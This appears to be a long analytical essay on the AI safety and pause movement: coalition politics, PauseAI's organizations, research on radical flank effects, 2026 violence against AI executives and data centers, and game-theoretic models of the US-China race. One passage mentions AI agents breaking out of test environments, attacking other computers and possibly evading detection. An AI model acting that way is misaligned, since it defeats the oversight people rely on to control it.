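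Groups with different grievances can cooperate much more easily for a day than over the long term. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) examined the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle and distinguished coalitions for a single event from enduring ones, which need more resources and rules for making decisions. The February march was an event coalition. Humans First needed its two wings to share a name, a budget and a reputation, which they failed to do.

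### How cheap concessions could divide an alliance

Suppose five groups form an alliance and their opponents can offer five concessions. The table is an illustration based on what each group has usually asked for. For performers, "contract protections" means limits on the use of AI, and for construction workers it means guarantees of union labor.

| Group | Paying for grid upgrades | Moving a site | Contract protections | Age checks | Training pause |
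|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Partly satisfied | Satisfied | No effect | No effect | Partly satisfied |
| Construction unions | No effect | Lose local work | Satisfied | No effect | Lose work |
| Performers | No effect | No effect | Satisfied | No effect | Partly satisfied |
| Parents | No effect | No effect | No effect | Mostly satisfied | No effect |
| Safety campaigners | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Satisfied |

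No single concession would satisfy every group. Age checks would do nothing about superintelligence. A pause in training would leave existing chatbots running, so it would do little for parents, and it would harm construction workers if companies then built fewer data centers.

A company that builds data centers, makes films and runs a chatbot could settle with most of these groups separately. Paying for power lines, signing a contract with the actors and checking its users' ages would cost a small fraction of the billions it might lose in a pause. Each deal would take people out of the campaign, and the safety campaigners would be left with roughly the supporters they started with.

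A government could do the same with votes. Suppose 80,000 voters would turn against it over AI, and it loses the next election if 50,000 do. It first makes data centers pay for grid upgrades, which wins back half the residents. Then it requires age checks, which wins back four-fifths of the parents.

| Group | Votes at risk | After the grid law | After age checks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 30,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
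| Construction unions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Performers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Parents | 25,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety campaigners | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 65,000 | 45,000 |

The government is now safe and can stop making concessions. It gives performers nothing because it never needed their votes. It has even less reason to grant a pause, which would gain the support of 10,000 safety campaigners but might make the construction workers angrier.

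Such a split can happen without anyone planning it, because politicians tend to start with whatever is popular and easy to deliver. In 2026 the House passed a bill on electricity costs, while no proposal resembling a pause came close to a vote.

The groups could promise not to settle separately, but that promise would be hard to keep. A parents' organization that turned down age checks to hold out for a pause would let down the children it exists to protect. The groups could more easily ask for things that several of them want. The declaration contains at least two: making AI companies liable for harm and testing systems before release. One law could require outside testers to check whether a chatbot encourages suicide and whether it can break into a hospital's computers. Legislators could still drop the second test and keep the first, so safety campaigners would need the parents to insist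 on both.

Groups that have already won their demands can also stay to help the others. They are more likely to stay if they trust that the others would have done the same for them, which is one reason long relationships matter more than signing the same statement.

### Leicht's case against a safety movement

In 2025, before Humans First existed, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued against building a popular movement. Each part of his argument could be right even if the others are wrong.

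He first argues that researchers do not yet know which policies would make advanced AI safe, and that the answer changes as the technology does. A small group of experts can change its position in a week, but members of a popular movement may treat a new demand as a betrayal. He points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 computing operations per training run, would now be making an unworkable demand.

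Better algorithms quickly make such a limit obsolete. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run of 10^25 operations can achieve what once took 36 times as many. A limit that once stopped a dangerous model would then allow an equally capable one.

PauseAI avoids part of this problem by asking for a treaty instead of a particular compute limit. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would support a better one, but they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". The demand for a treaty should stay relevant longer than a specific limit would, though someone would still have to write limits into the treaty and keep updating them.

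Leicht also argues that supporters cannot see whether they are making progress. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits while pursuing the same goal. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may be harmful. For example, if public pressure persuaded a company to keep its best models for internal use, outsiders would know less about them.

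The events of 2026 made this weakness a bit less severe, because campaigners can now count incidents in which AI agents break out of test environments or attack other computers. But the count could fall either because models have become safer or because they are better at avoiding detection, so it is much less reliable than a count of road deaths.

Leicht's best-supported argument is about movement capture, in which a different cause takes over a movement's demands. A safety movement needs people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, because too few people worry mainly about losing control of AI. Leicht expects these more popular causes to set the agenda eventually. Politicians could then respond with rules that satisfy people who want "AI regulation" but do little about the danger safety campaigners care about.

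A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

Recruitment can change a group's priorities. Suppose a group of 1,000 people who all care most about extinction grows to 10,000. If half of the recruits share that priority, 5,500 members hold it, which is still a majority. If the group recruits mainly at data center protests and only one in ten recruits shares it, the total is 1,900, and the founders would lose a vote on what to demand.

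The AI industry could also capture the movement. Another commenter passed on a warning that experienced political actors tend to take control of public anger that amateurs have stirred up. AI companies might form a consortium to regulate themselves, get a treaty exemption for their "safety research" and use the rules to shut out competitors. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government set up in 1887 to regulate the railroads. The railroads may later have used it against their rivals.

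PauseAI replied that a precise demand makes this kind of substitution easier to notice. In one small example, an Australian PauseAI volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, and within minutes a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate campaigns, warned that companies could use them the way they had used greenwashing. That quick response is reassuring, but a movement with a million members would find it harder to stay so alert than a meeting of experienced volunteers.

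Leicht also worries that organized support looks manufactured. He wrote that Trump administration officials were already watching which safety donors funded what, and dismissing advice they could trace to those donors. Critics soon called Humans First fake, pointing to a loan from the Center for AI Safety, although the center had not hidden its role and real people came to the meetings. Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer of the New York meeting, had also endorsed the March declaration as a member of the Center for AI Safety.

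Still, critics may have attacked Humans First because they took it seriously, and opponents can make the same criticism of nearly any group that has a donor. Without funding, the group might never have held a meeting, and it is hard to know how many officials would have listened to it.

Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists, workers or young people. He praises Encode, the youth organization, for working on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such groups are harder to capture because they never claimed to pursue anything beyond their constituency's interests. Narrow alliances across party lines may also be easier to form. Axios reports that Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, has been looking for common ground with libertarians on surveillance.

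This is probably good advice for someone who wants audits and transparency, but it is less useful to someone who wants a pause. Narrow groups could each accept a separate concession, as in the table, and none would have a reason to ask for the pause.

### The case for finding allies

McCoy, who was still at Humans First at the time, told Transformer that Leicht's view reflects a dislike of politics among safety advocates. He argued that Congress will pass something on AI whether or not they take part, and that the groups that participate will decide what it contains. If safety advocates stay away, their concerns "will be left out". He also thinks that persuasion alone can never match the industry's money, and that they need allies with power of their own.

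McCoy calls the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centers symptoms of one disease, an unaccountable small group of investors and executives, rather than distractions from the danger of superintelligence. This view could give the groups a common identity as well as a common opponent, but it does not give them a common remedy. For example, public ownership of AI companies would remove the billionaires, but the companies might still build superintelligence.

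John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains the risk of extinction to the public, takes a more tactical view. Extinction is his main worry too, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach people. He describes a family in Ohio in which the father dislikes his employer's new AI policy, a company is building a data center behind the local school, the teenager talks to a chatbot all day and an older child wants to leave college for a construction job. He would approach each of them about the concern they already have. He says less about how to get them from those concerns to supporting a treaty.

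PauseAI's supporters add that Leicht compares having a movement with having none, when the likely alternative is a different movement. Public anger about AI is growing anyway. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, wrote that if PauseAI does not organize that anger, somebody else will organize it around jobs, copyright or some other risk. This is a good answer to the claim that safety groups would introduce chaos into politics. It is a weaker answer to the worry about capture, because safety groups could recruit the members and still lose control of the movement.

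A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation found that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, according to Transformer. Each side of the debate can use this finding. Safety campaigners who cannot attract a crowd by themselves need allies, but if nearly everyone in the alliance ranks extinction last, the allies are likely to trade away demands about it before any others.

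Despite the ranking, many people support the safety campaigners' demands. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters cited alongside the March declaration, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe, nearly as many as the 73 percent who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Allies may therefore be willing to support a ban if they don't have to give up anything for it. Safety campaigners could make that more likely by first helping allies with their own campaigns.

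Another approach is to list many grievances but ask for only one thing. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular online video creators, mentions scams, deepfakes, children, and artists who must compete with copies of themselves. Its only request is a global slowdown through international agreements. This fits the Belgian experiment in which politicians responded better to marchers who stuck to one demand. A coalition with one demand should also be harder to split, because there is no lesser demand to grant that would satisfy only some of its members. However, signing takes seconds, and someone who signed because of deepfakes may not stay involved through years of treaty negotiations.

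### Two organizations called PauseAI

Even people who share a demand may prefer to organize separately. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands, and Fortune (2026) describes PauseAI US as a separate organization led by Holly Elmore.

PauseAI and PauseAI US want nearly the same thing, and both seek a global treaty. PauseAI US wants the treaty to prevent smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, and it also asks for federal and state safeguards. Elmore endorsed the March declaration, as did PauseAI Spain, a chapter of the international group.

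Their public statements leave the relationship unclear. PauseAI's website presents PauseAI US as one of the national organizations in its network, each of which runs its own campaigns. Da Rui and Fournes call it "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach" and say their essay is not about it. Both descriptions can be true if PauseAI US is legally independent but still belongs to the network. Under the charter that PauseAI Global (2026) adopted in March, chapters have considerable autonomy but are expected to share a mission, values and message. It is unclear how far the charter applies to PauseAI US.

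Neither organization seems to have said publicly when or why they came to have separate leaders, and they may never have been a single organization. When commenters asked for the history, PauseAI said it would explain more later.

They have also said little about how their approaches differ. A PauseAI US employee wrote that the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts, which resembles what PauseAI does elsewhere. The employee also defended Elmore's practice of telling people who join AI companies that doing so is morally wrong. Elmore wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she had lost a job and a community she loved among effective altruists by pursuing PauseAI, though she still thought PauseAI and effective altruists had a lot of common cause. None of this shows that her stance toward AI companies or their employees separates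 PauseAI US from PauseAI.

Money is at least one reason for these groups to compete. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes such groups as very underfunded. Some readers of da Rui and Fournes's essay were openly deciding which of the two to support. In January, Gates had founded another such group, Humans in Control, which also wants an international agreement and tries to appeal to both parties.

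Separate organizations can be useful. An American group can lobby Congress without waiting for approval from Europe, and a scandal or a funding crisis at one need not close the other. But the organizations share a name, and one commenter doubted that any disclaimer would stop the public from crediting or blaming each for what the other does.

The shared name could matter more if campaigners ever got close to a deal. Another commenter recalled that American politicians in the civil rights era knew which leaders to call to find out what would end the protests. A senator seeking a deal with the pause movement would have to find out which of the two groups called PauseAI could speak for it, and whether the other would accept the terms.

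## Do confrontation and violence help or harm the cause?

Disruptive protest usually makes the public like the protesters less. In some studies it also makes moderate groups with the same cause a little more popular, but a much larger experiment found no such benefit. Violence against people has produced no identifiable gains for AI campaigners, and it gives companies and police a reason to treat peaceful protesters as dangerous.

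### Four kinds of action

People use "radical" for different kinds of action. Lawful protest includes marches, boycotts and the hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law without violence, and usually accepting the penalty. Property damage ranges from graffiti to wrecked equipment. Violence against people includes threats and failed attacks as well as injuries.

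Nearly all organized action on AI has been lawful, and Stop AI is the main exception. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times, and police have arrested some of them. The activists wanted to argue to a jury that the danger from AI justified the blockades. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. That brought the group publicity, but OpenAI kept training its models.

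People can be arrested without having planned to break the law. In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe police arresting residents at public meetings.

Property damage is harder to connect to any AI campaign. People burned several Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles in June 2025, for example, but they did so during protests over immigration raids.

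### Do radicals help moderates?

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's most confrontational groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major American civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970 and concluded that radical action had helped the moderates. But it is hard to tell from donation records whether the radical action came before the moderates' increased support. A group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already attracting more support.

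Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided that problem in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* by running two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied whether the first group marched peacefully or used tactics such as damaging property, and separately whether its demands were moderate or extreme. Any difference in support for the second group therefore had to come from what people had read about the first.

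In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 when the other group used radical tactics, compared with 69.3 when it was peaceful. Willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event rose from 48.9 to 53.1. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Both gains in support are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Support for the radical group in the animal rights experiment fell by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain.

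Extreme tactics significantly raised support for the moderate group, but extreme demands did not. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI's treaty look reasonable, though Stop AI's blockades might do more.

A study of a real campaign found a similar result. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week blockading the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had 1,741 British adults surveyed just before the blockade and 1,415 of them surveyed again afterward. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

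That rise is weak evidence by itself, because a United Nations climate conference was taking place at the same time. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is stronger evidence. But the researchers had no comparison group, because the whole country had been exposed to the blockade. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would also have heard about both the blockade and the conference. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with greater support for climate policies. The link was slightly negative, though that could easily be chance.

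The largest of these experiments points the other way. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four protests on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transportation and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Extreme protests also did not increase support for a more moderate group.

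Chance probably doesn't explain the French result. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the four protests and a control condition, each group had about 1,600 people. A gain as big as the one Simpson and colleagues found would then be about four times the standard error, so the French experiment should have detected it. The results may differ because of the country or because of how the descriptions introduced the moderate group.

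Smaller studies also have mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about protests. Among 485 participants in a British experiment on university catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. Among 455 in an American experiment on fracking, it instead lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 511 people in Britain and 178 Australian students, in which blockades and spray paint hurt the activists' image but did not reduce support for climate action.

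People report a more negative effect when asked directly. In a survey reported in the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 percent said disruptive but nonviolent protests reduced their support for efforts on climate change, and 13 percent said they increased it. Among Republicans, 69 percent reported a decrease, compared with 27 percent of Democrats. But people are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and someone who never supported climate action can still say that a roadblock reduced their support.

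None of these studies concerns AI, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that does. Climate protesters also had the advantage that most people had already made up their minds about climate change. Someone who first hears of an AI pause because protesters have blocked a road has no earlier opinion of the idea to weigh against the disruption.

### Can the public tell the groups apart?

Moderates gain from radicals only by contrast, so people have to see the two as separate. Participants in Simpson and colleagues' experiments read about two named groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. The researchers warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one.

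Radical tactics can help or hurt a moderate group, depending on how many people confuse it with the radicals. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the tactics raise support for the moderates by 4 points among people who can tell the two groups apart and lower it by 10 points among people who can't. If *c* is the share of the public who can't, the average change in points is 4(1 − *c*) − 10*c*, or 4 − 14*c*. The moderates lose support overall if *c* is above two-sevenths, or about 29 percent.

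Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century before the M25 blockade, and about nine in ten people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. AI groups are much less familiar. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and two organizations are called PauseAI. Journalists can blur the differences further. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer", a label also applied to academics who sign open letters. I suspect most AI groups are above the 29 percent line in this example, so a radical flank would be a liability for them at present.

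Moderates can reduce the confusion by publicly rejecting the radicals' tactics. Simpson and colleagues think this could strengthen the contrast, though the moderate groups in their study never did it. But it also means quarreling in public with people the moderates may want at the next march.

### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after learning of a threat that it linked to a man who had belonged to Stop AI, but no attack followed. The group said that he had renounced nonviolence and was no longer a member, that it had alerted the police, and that it remained committed to nonviolence.

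Early on April 6, 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home, and neither was hurt. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a data center that Gibson supported, according to Good Morning America (2026). Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) described the shooting as the first time opposition to data centers in the area had turned violent.

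On April 10 a man attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary device and then, prosecutors say, threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. The attack injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, who they say was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire also struck the house a few days later, but this shouldn't be counted as violence over AI without a known motive.

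The suspect faces state charges including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, after a judge had ordered him held until trial. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" and says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

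The latest published account of the case, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), reported on July 8 that a judge had set an August 19 preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show enough evidence for a trial. The defense said the defendant qualified for diversion, which replaces prosecution with mental health treatment, but that it was not seeking diversion at that point. As of December 2026, there is no public report of a trial or verdict, so the charges remain unproven.

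PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

### What followed the attacks

None of this violence had a visible effect on AI development. Gibson continued to back the data center. OpenAI released more capable models later in the year, and its pauses followed its own security failures.

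Violence didn't visibly turn the public against AI's critics either. Opposition to data centers was higher in the summer of 2026 than before the Indianapolis shooting, though it might have grown more without the shooting. Nobody seems to have asked voters whether the attacks changed their views. Omar Wasow's finding that violent protests reduced the Democratic vote in 1968 is a reason for caution, but those protests were far larger than anything connected with AI.

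The effect on how companies treat the public is easier to see. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that executives were reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products. Executives who fear for their families are less likely to walk outside and talk to protesters.

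Companies may also start watching their critics more closely. Krištopaitytė (2026) made this claim about Anthropic in a September article, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Other outlets do not appear to have confirmed it, and a system that looks for threats would be quite different from one that tracks lawful organizers.

Governments can punish protesters severely even when the protesters hurt nobody, as Britain has done. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam to five years in prison, and four other activists to four years each, for conspiring to organize the M25 blockade. An appeal court shortened the sentences the following March. Parliament had tightened the law on public nuisance a few months before the blockade, partly in response to earlier climate protests, and in 2023 it created new offenses for protesters who lock themselves to objects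 or disrupt major infrastructure. The week of protest may have won Friends of the Earth some support, but the protest's organizers went to prison for it. In the United States, more than a dozen states raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and similar sites after the 2016 protests against the Dakota Access pipeline, and legislators could do the same for data centers.

### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

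The case against such warnings is that someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everybody may decide that anything is justified to stop them. They may accept the warning but ignore advice to stay peaceful. The suspect in the Altman case had apparently heard both the warning and the advice. His lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures to address the danger of AI on humanity".

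The danger of AI doesn't justify violence, even for someone who cares only about results. An attack on an executive leaves the company's models, researchers and investors in place, and it doesn't stop the company's rivals. It also discredits the people asking governments for a treaty, which is the only remedy most of these campaigners think would work. But this argument can only persuade people who are reasoning clearly, and the defense says the suspect was not.

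Those who favor a mass movement reply that people will be frightened anyway, because they read the news and some of the direst warnings come from the AI companies. Altman and Hassabis both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Supporters argue that an organization gives frightened people something peaceful to do and puts them among others who may notice if one of them becomes dangerous. The best example so far is Stop AI's decision to alert the police about its former member.

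They also point to the climate movement, which has told people for decades that civilization is at stake. Millions have marched, some have blocked roads, and very few have attacked anyone. But climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, whereas many AI campaigners expect a catastrophe within years and blame a handful of companies with famous leaders. The American movement against abortion may be a closer comparison, because many of its members believe that doctors are killing children. It has had churches, lobbyists and huge lawful marches since the 1970s, but these peaceful outlets did not stop extremists, a tiny fraction of the movement, from murdering at least 11 people since 1993.

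The attacks of 2026 don't settle the argument. The suspect in the Altman case had used a peaceful group's forum, but one case can't show whether that delayed him, encouraged him or made no difference. The Indianapolis note was about data centers, so that shooting might have happened even without talk of extinction. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, looks to the history of terrorist causes for guidance, which makes sense when so few cases involve AI.

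The AI industry's own rhetoric may also contribute to extremism. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) say the industry often describes AI as both disruptive and inevitable, which can make people desperate. If they are right, a campaigner who says AI could kill everyone but voters can still stop it may do less harm than an executive who says AI will take people's jobs whatever they do.

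## Can public pressure work while companies and countries race?

A company or country that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. This is the strongest reason to doubt that public pressure can change how AI develops. Even if a movement got everything it wanted in the United States, a Chinese company might build the systems it opposed a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a US-China safety treaty seemed "fanciful", according to the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Whether he is right depends on what each country would do if it expected the other to hold back.

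### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, reduces the race to a single choice for each of two countries, between developing AI carefully and going faster by spending less on reducing risks. Going faster makes a country more likely to finish first, but if either country does it, both face an extra risk of catastrophe.

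Here is their game with made-up numbers. The winner gets 100 points and the loser 20. Two countries that choose the same speed have equal chances of winning, while a fast country beats a careful one three times in four. If either goes fast, both lose 10 points for the added risk. Each cell gives the average score for the United States first, then for China.

| | China is careful | China goes fast |
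|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| United States goes fast | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The United States does better by going fast whether China is careful (70 instead of 60) or also goes fast (50 instead of 30). The same is true for China, so both go fast and get 50, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

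Now suppose the shared risk costs each country 30 points instead of 10.

| | China is careful | China goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| United States goes fast | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A country now does better by being careful if it expects the other to be careful, but still does better by going fast if it expects the other to go fast. Both countries being careful and both going fast can each last, so the choice depends on whether each trusts the other to be careful. This change happens when the shared cost exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for winning and losing and *x* is a careful country's chance of beating a fast one. Here that is 0.25 × 80, or 20 points.

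### What pressure at home can change

A movement can add a political penalty for going fast, such as lost votes. In the first game, that penalty has to be fairly large to matter, and even then it may not reduce the risk.

| Political cost of going fast | What the United States does | What China does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes fast | Goes fast |
| 15 points, in the United States only | Goes fast, but would be careful if China were | Goes fast |
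| 25 points, in the United States only | Is careful | Goes fast |
| 15 points in both countries | Is careful if it trusts China to be | Is careful if it trusts the United States to be |

In the third row, the American movement has won at home, but the danger remains because one fast country is enough to create it. The movement's main effect is to make China more likely to finish first. In the last row, a smaller cost on each side allows both to hold back.

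Public pressure in one country can do more in the second game, where the shared risk is higher. In that game, the United States should be careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that China will be. If the president would also lose 5 points at home for going fast, the required confidence falls to one-half. Visible opposition in America may also persuade Chinese leaders that an American promise to slow down is sincere. Inspections could more directly assure each side that the other is being careful, which is why Abraham and colleagues think cooperation depends on ways to verify it.

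The same reasoning applies to companies, except that one national law can bind all the companies in a country.

These games leave out a good deal. Neither table includes a pause, which would go further than the careful development in the RAND model. Abraham and colleagues also point out that going fast might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. Campaigners could make such a backlash more likely, which would reduce the advantage of going fast.

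### How afraid would governments have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that two self-interested governments would both pause if they thought losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. A country that pauses is less likely to finish first, but still can. The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched countries. It gives the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, so 2 means the harm is twice as large as the benefit.

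| Situation | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and a small lead nearly decides the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A small lead nearly decides the race, but the loser keeps some of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The thresholds in the middle column are surprisingly low, given that superintelligence might kill everybody. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause can last whenever building superintelligence is more than 10 percent likely to end in catastrophe. One reader objected that leaders might value winning far more than this assumes, for example because they hope superintelligence will save them from aging.

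A movement could therefore help by making governments take the danger more seriously, even if it never threatened any politician's seat. Roussel and colleagues think this shift has already begun, and cite the open letters and polls of 2023, President Biden's order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. That evidence is rather weak, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and most of the evidence comes from the United States and its allies. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also treats each country as a single decision maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election every four years may not choose what best serves the country's long-term interests.

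In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) question whether racing would make even the leading country safer. People who favor a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but a rival that shared this assumption would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centers before the system was finished. They conclude that well-informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Their argument depends on governments sharing that assumption, and a government that sees AI mainly as a source of economic growth may not see racing as dangerous.

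### Would China race regardless?

China's official policy is to develop AI quickly and keep it under control. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Ma interpreted as a sign that Beijing now treats AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy (*Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, 2026). Xi compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, but also asked how people can "get along with thinking machines" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). According to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, he called on countries to pay more attention to the risks and keep AI safe and controllable. None of these statements is an offer to pause. Chinese companies are also investing heavily. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for reaching superintelligence,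 backed by more than $53 billion.

Some prominent Chinese scientists want firmer limits on AI. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, joined Western researchers in Beijing to state that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Scientists like Yao may have more influence on the government than a crowd would, because officials already consult them.

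The Chinese public seems much less worried about AI than the American public. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83 percent of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, and online surveys in China tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers.

Local protests in China sometimes succeed. In 2007, thousands marched against a planned chemical plant in the city of Xiamen, and the authorities moved it down the coast. National movements are much harder to build. Researchers at Harvard found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. Protests against Covid restrictions still spread to many cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions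 within weeks. The policy was already failing to contain the virus, so the protests were only one reason for the change.

An American-style movement in China is therefore unlikely, but Chinese leaders don't need one to slow AI down. The Communist Party has already imposed binding rules on AI that generates text and images, and it could impose stricter ones without voters' approval. Foreign campaigners would have to persuade a small number of officials, who worry about losing control of the country as well as losing the AI race.

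### Could the United States act first?

The United States has unusual power over the chips used to train AI. American companies design most of the best ones, and nearly all are made in Taiwan with machines from a single Dutch company. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, propose a global halt to the production of new AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors stopping work on the most advanced AI. Rival governments could easily verify such a halt, because chip factories are huge, expensive and few. Barnett and colleagues think one country might impose the halt alone as a last resort.

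Suppose that, in the first game, chip controls reduce a racing China's chance of beating a careful United States from 75 to 60 percent. China would then average 58 points by racing and 60 by being careful, so it would no longer gain by racing. The United States still would, but the 15-point political penalty from the earlier example would remove that gain, so public pressure in the United States alone could be enough to slow both countries.

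This is probably the best case for a national movement, but it needs a government willing to give up its own lead. So far Washington has used chip controls to stay ahead, though inconsistently. In December 2025, for example, Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to China. Chinese leaders would have good reason to treat a chip embargo as an attack unless America visibly slowed down too. The Netherlands and Taiwan would also have to cooperate.

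The leverage also shrinks with time. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. On those forecasts, a halt in 2025 would have prevented about 99 percent of the chips expected by 2030, while a halt in 2027 would prevent about 90 percent. China may also have more chip factories of its own by 2027.

### Would companies move abroad?

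Companies already build data centers in many countries, so strict local rules could push the next one to a country with looser regulation. Relocation can move the danger elsewhere, as it did with the Xiamen plant, which exploded at its new site in 2015. But moving a whole company is much harder than building a data center abroad, because a frontier developer needs its researchers, investors and supply of chips. An American company remains subject to American law even when it trains a model in the Persian Gulf. If the US government chooses to, it can also attach conditions to chip exports.

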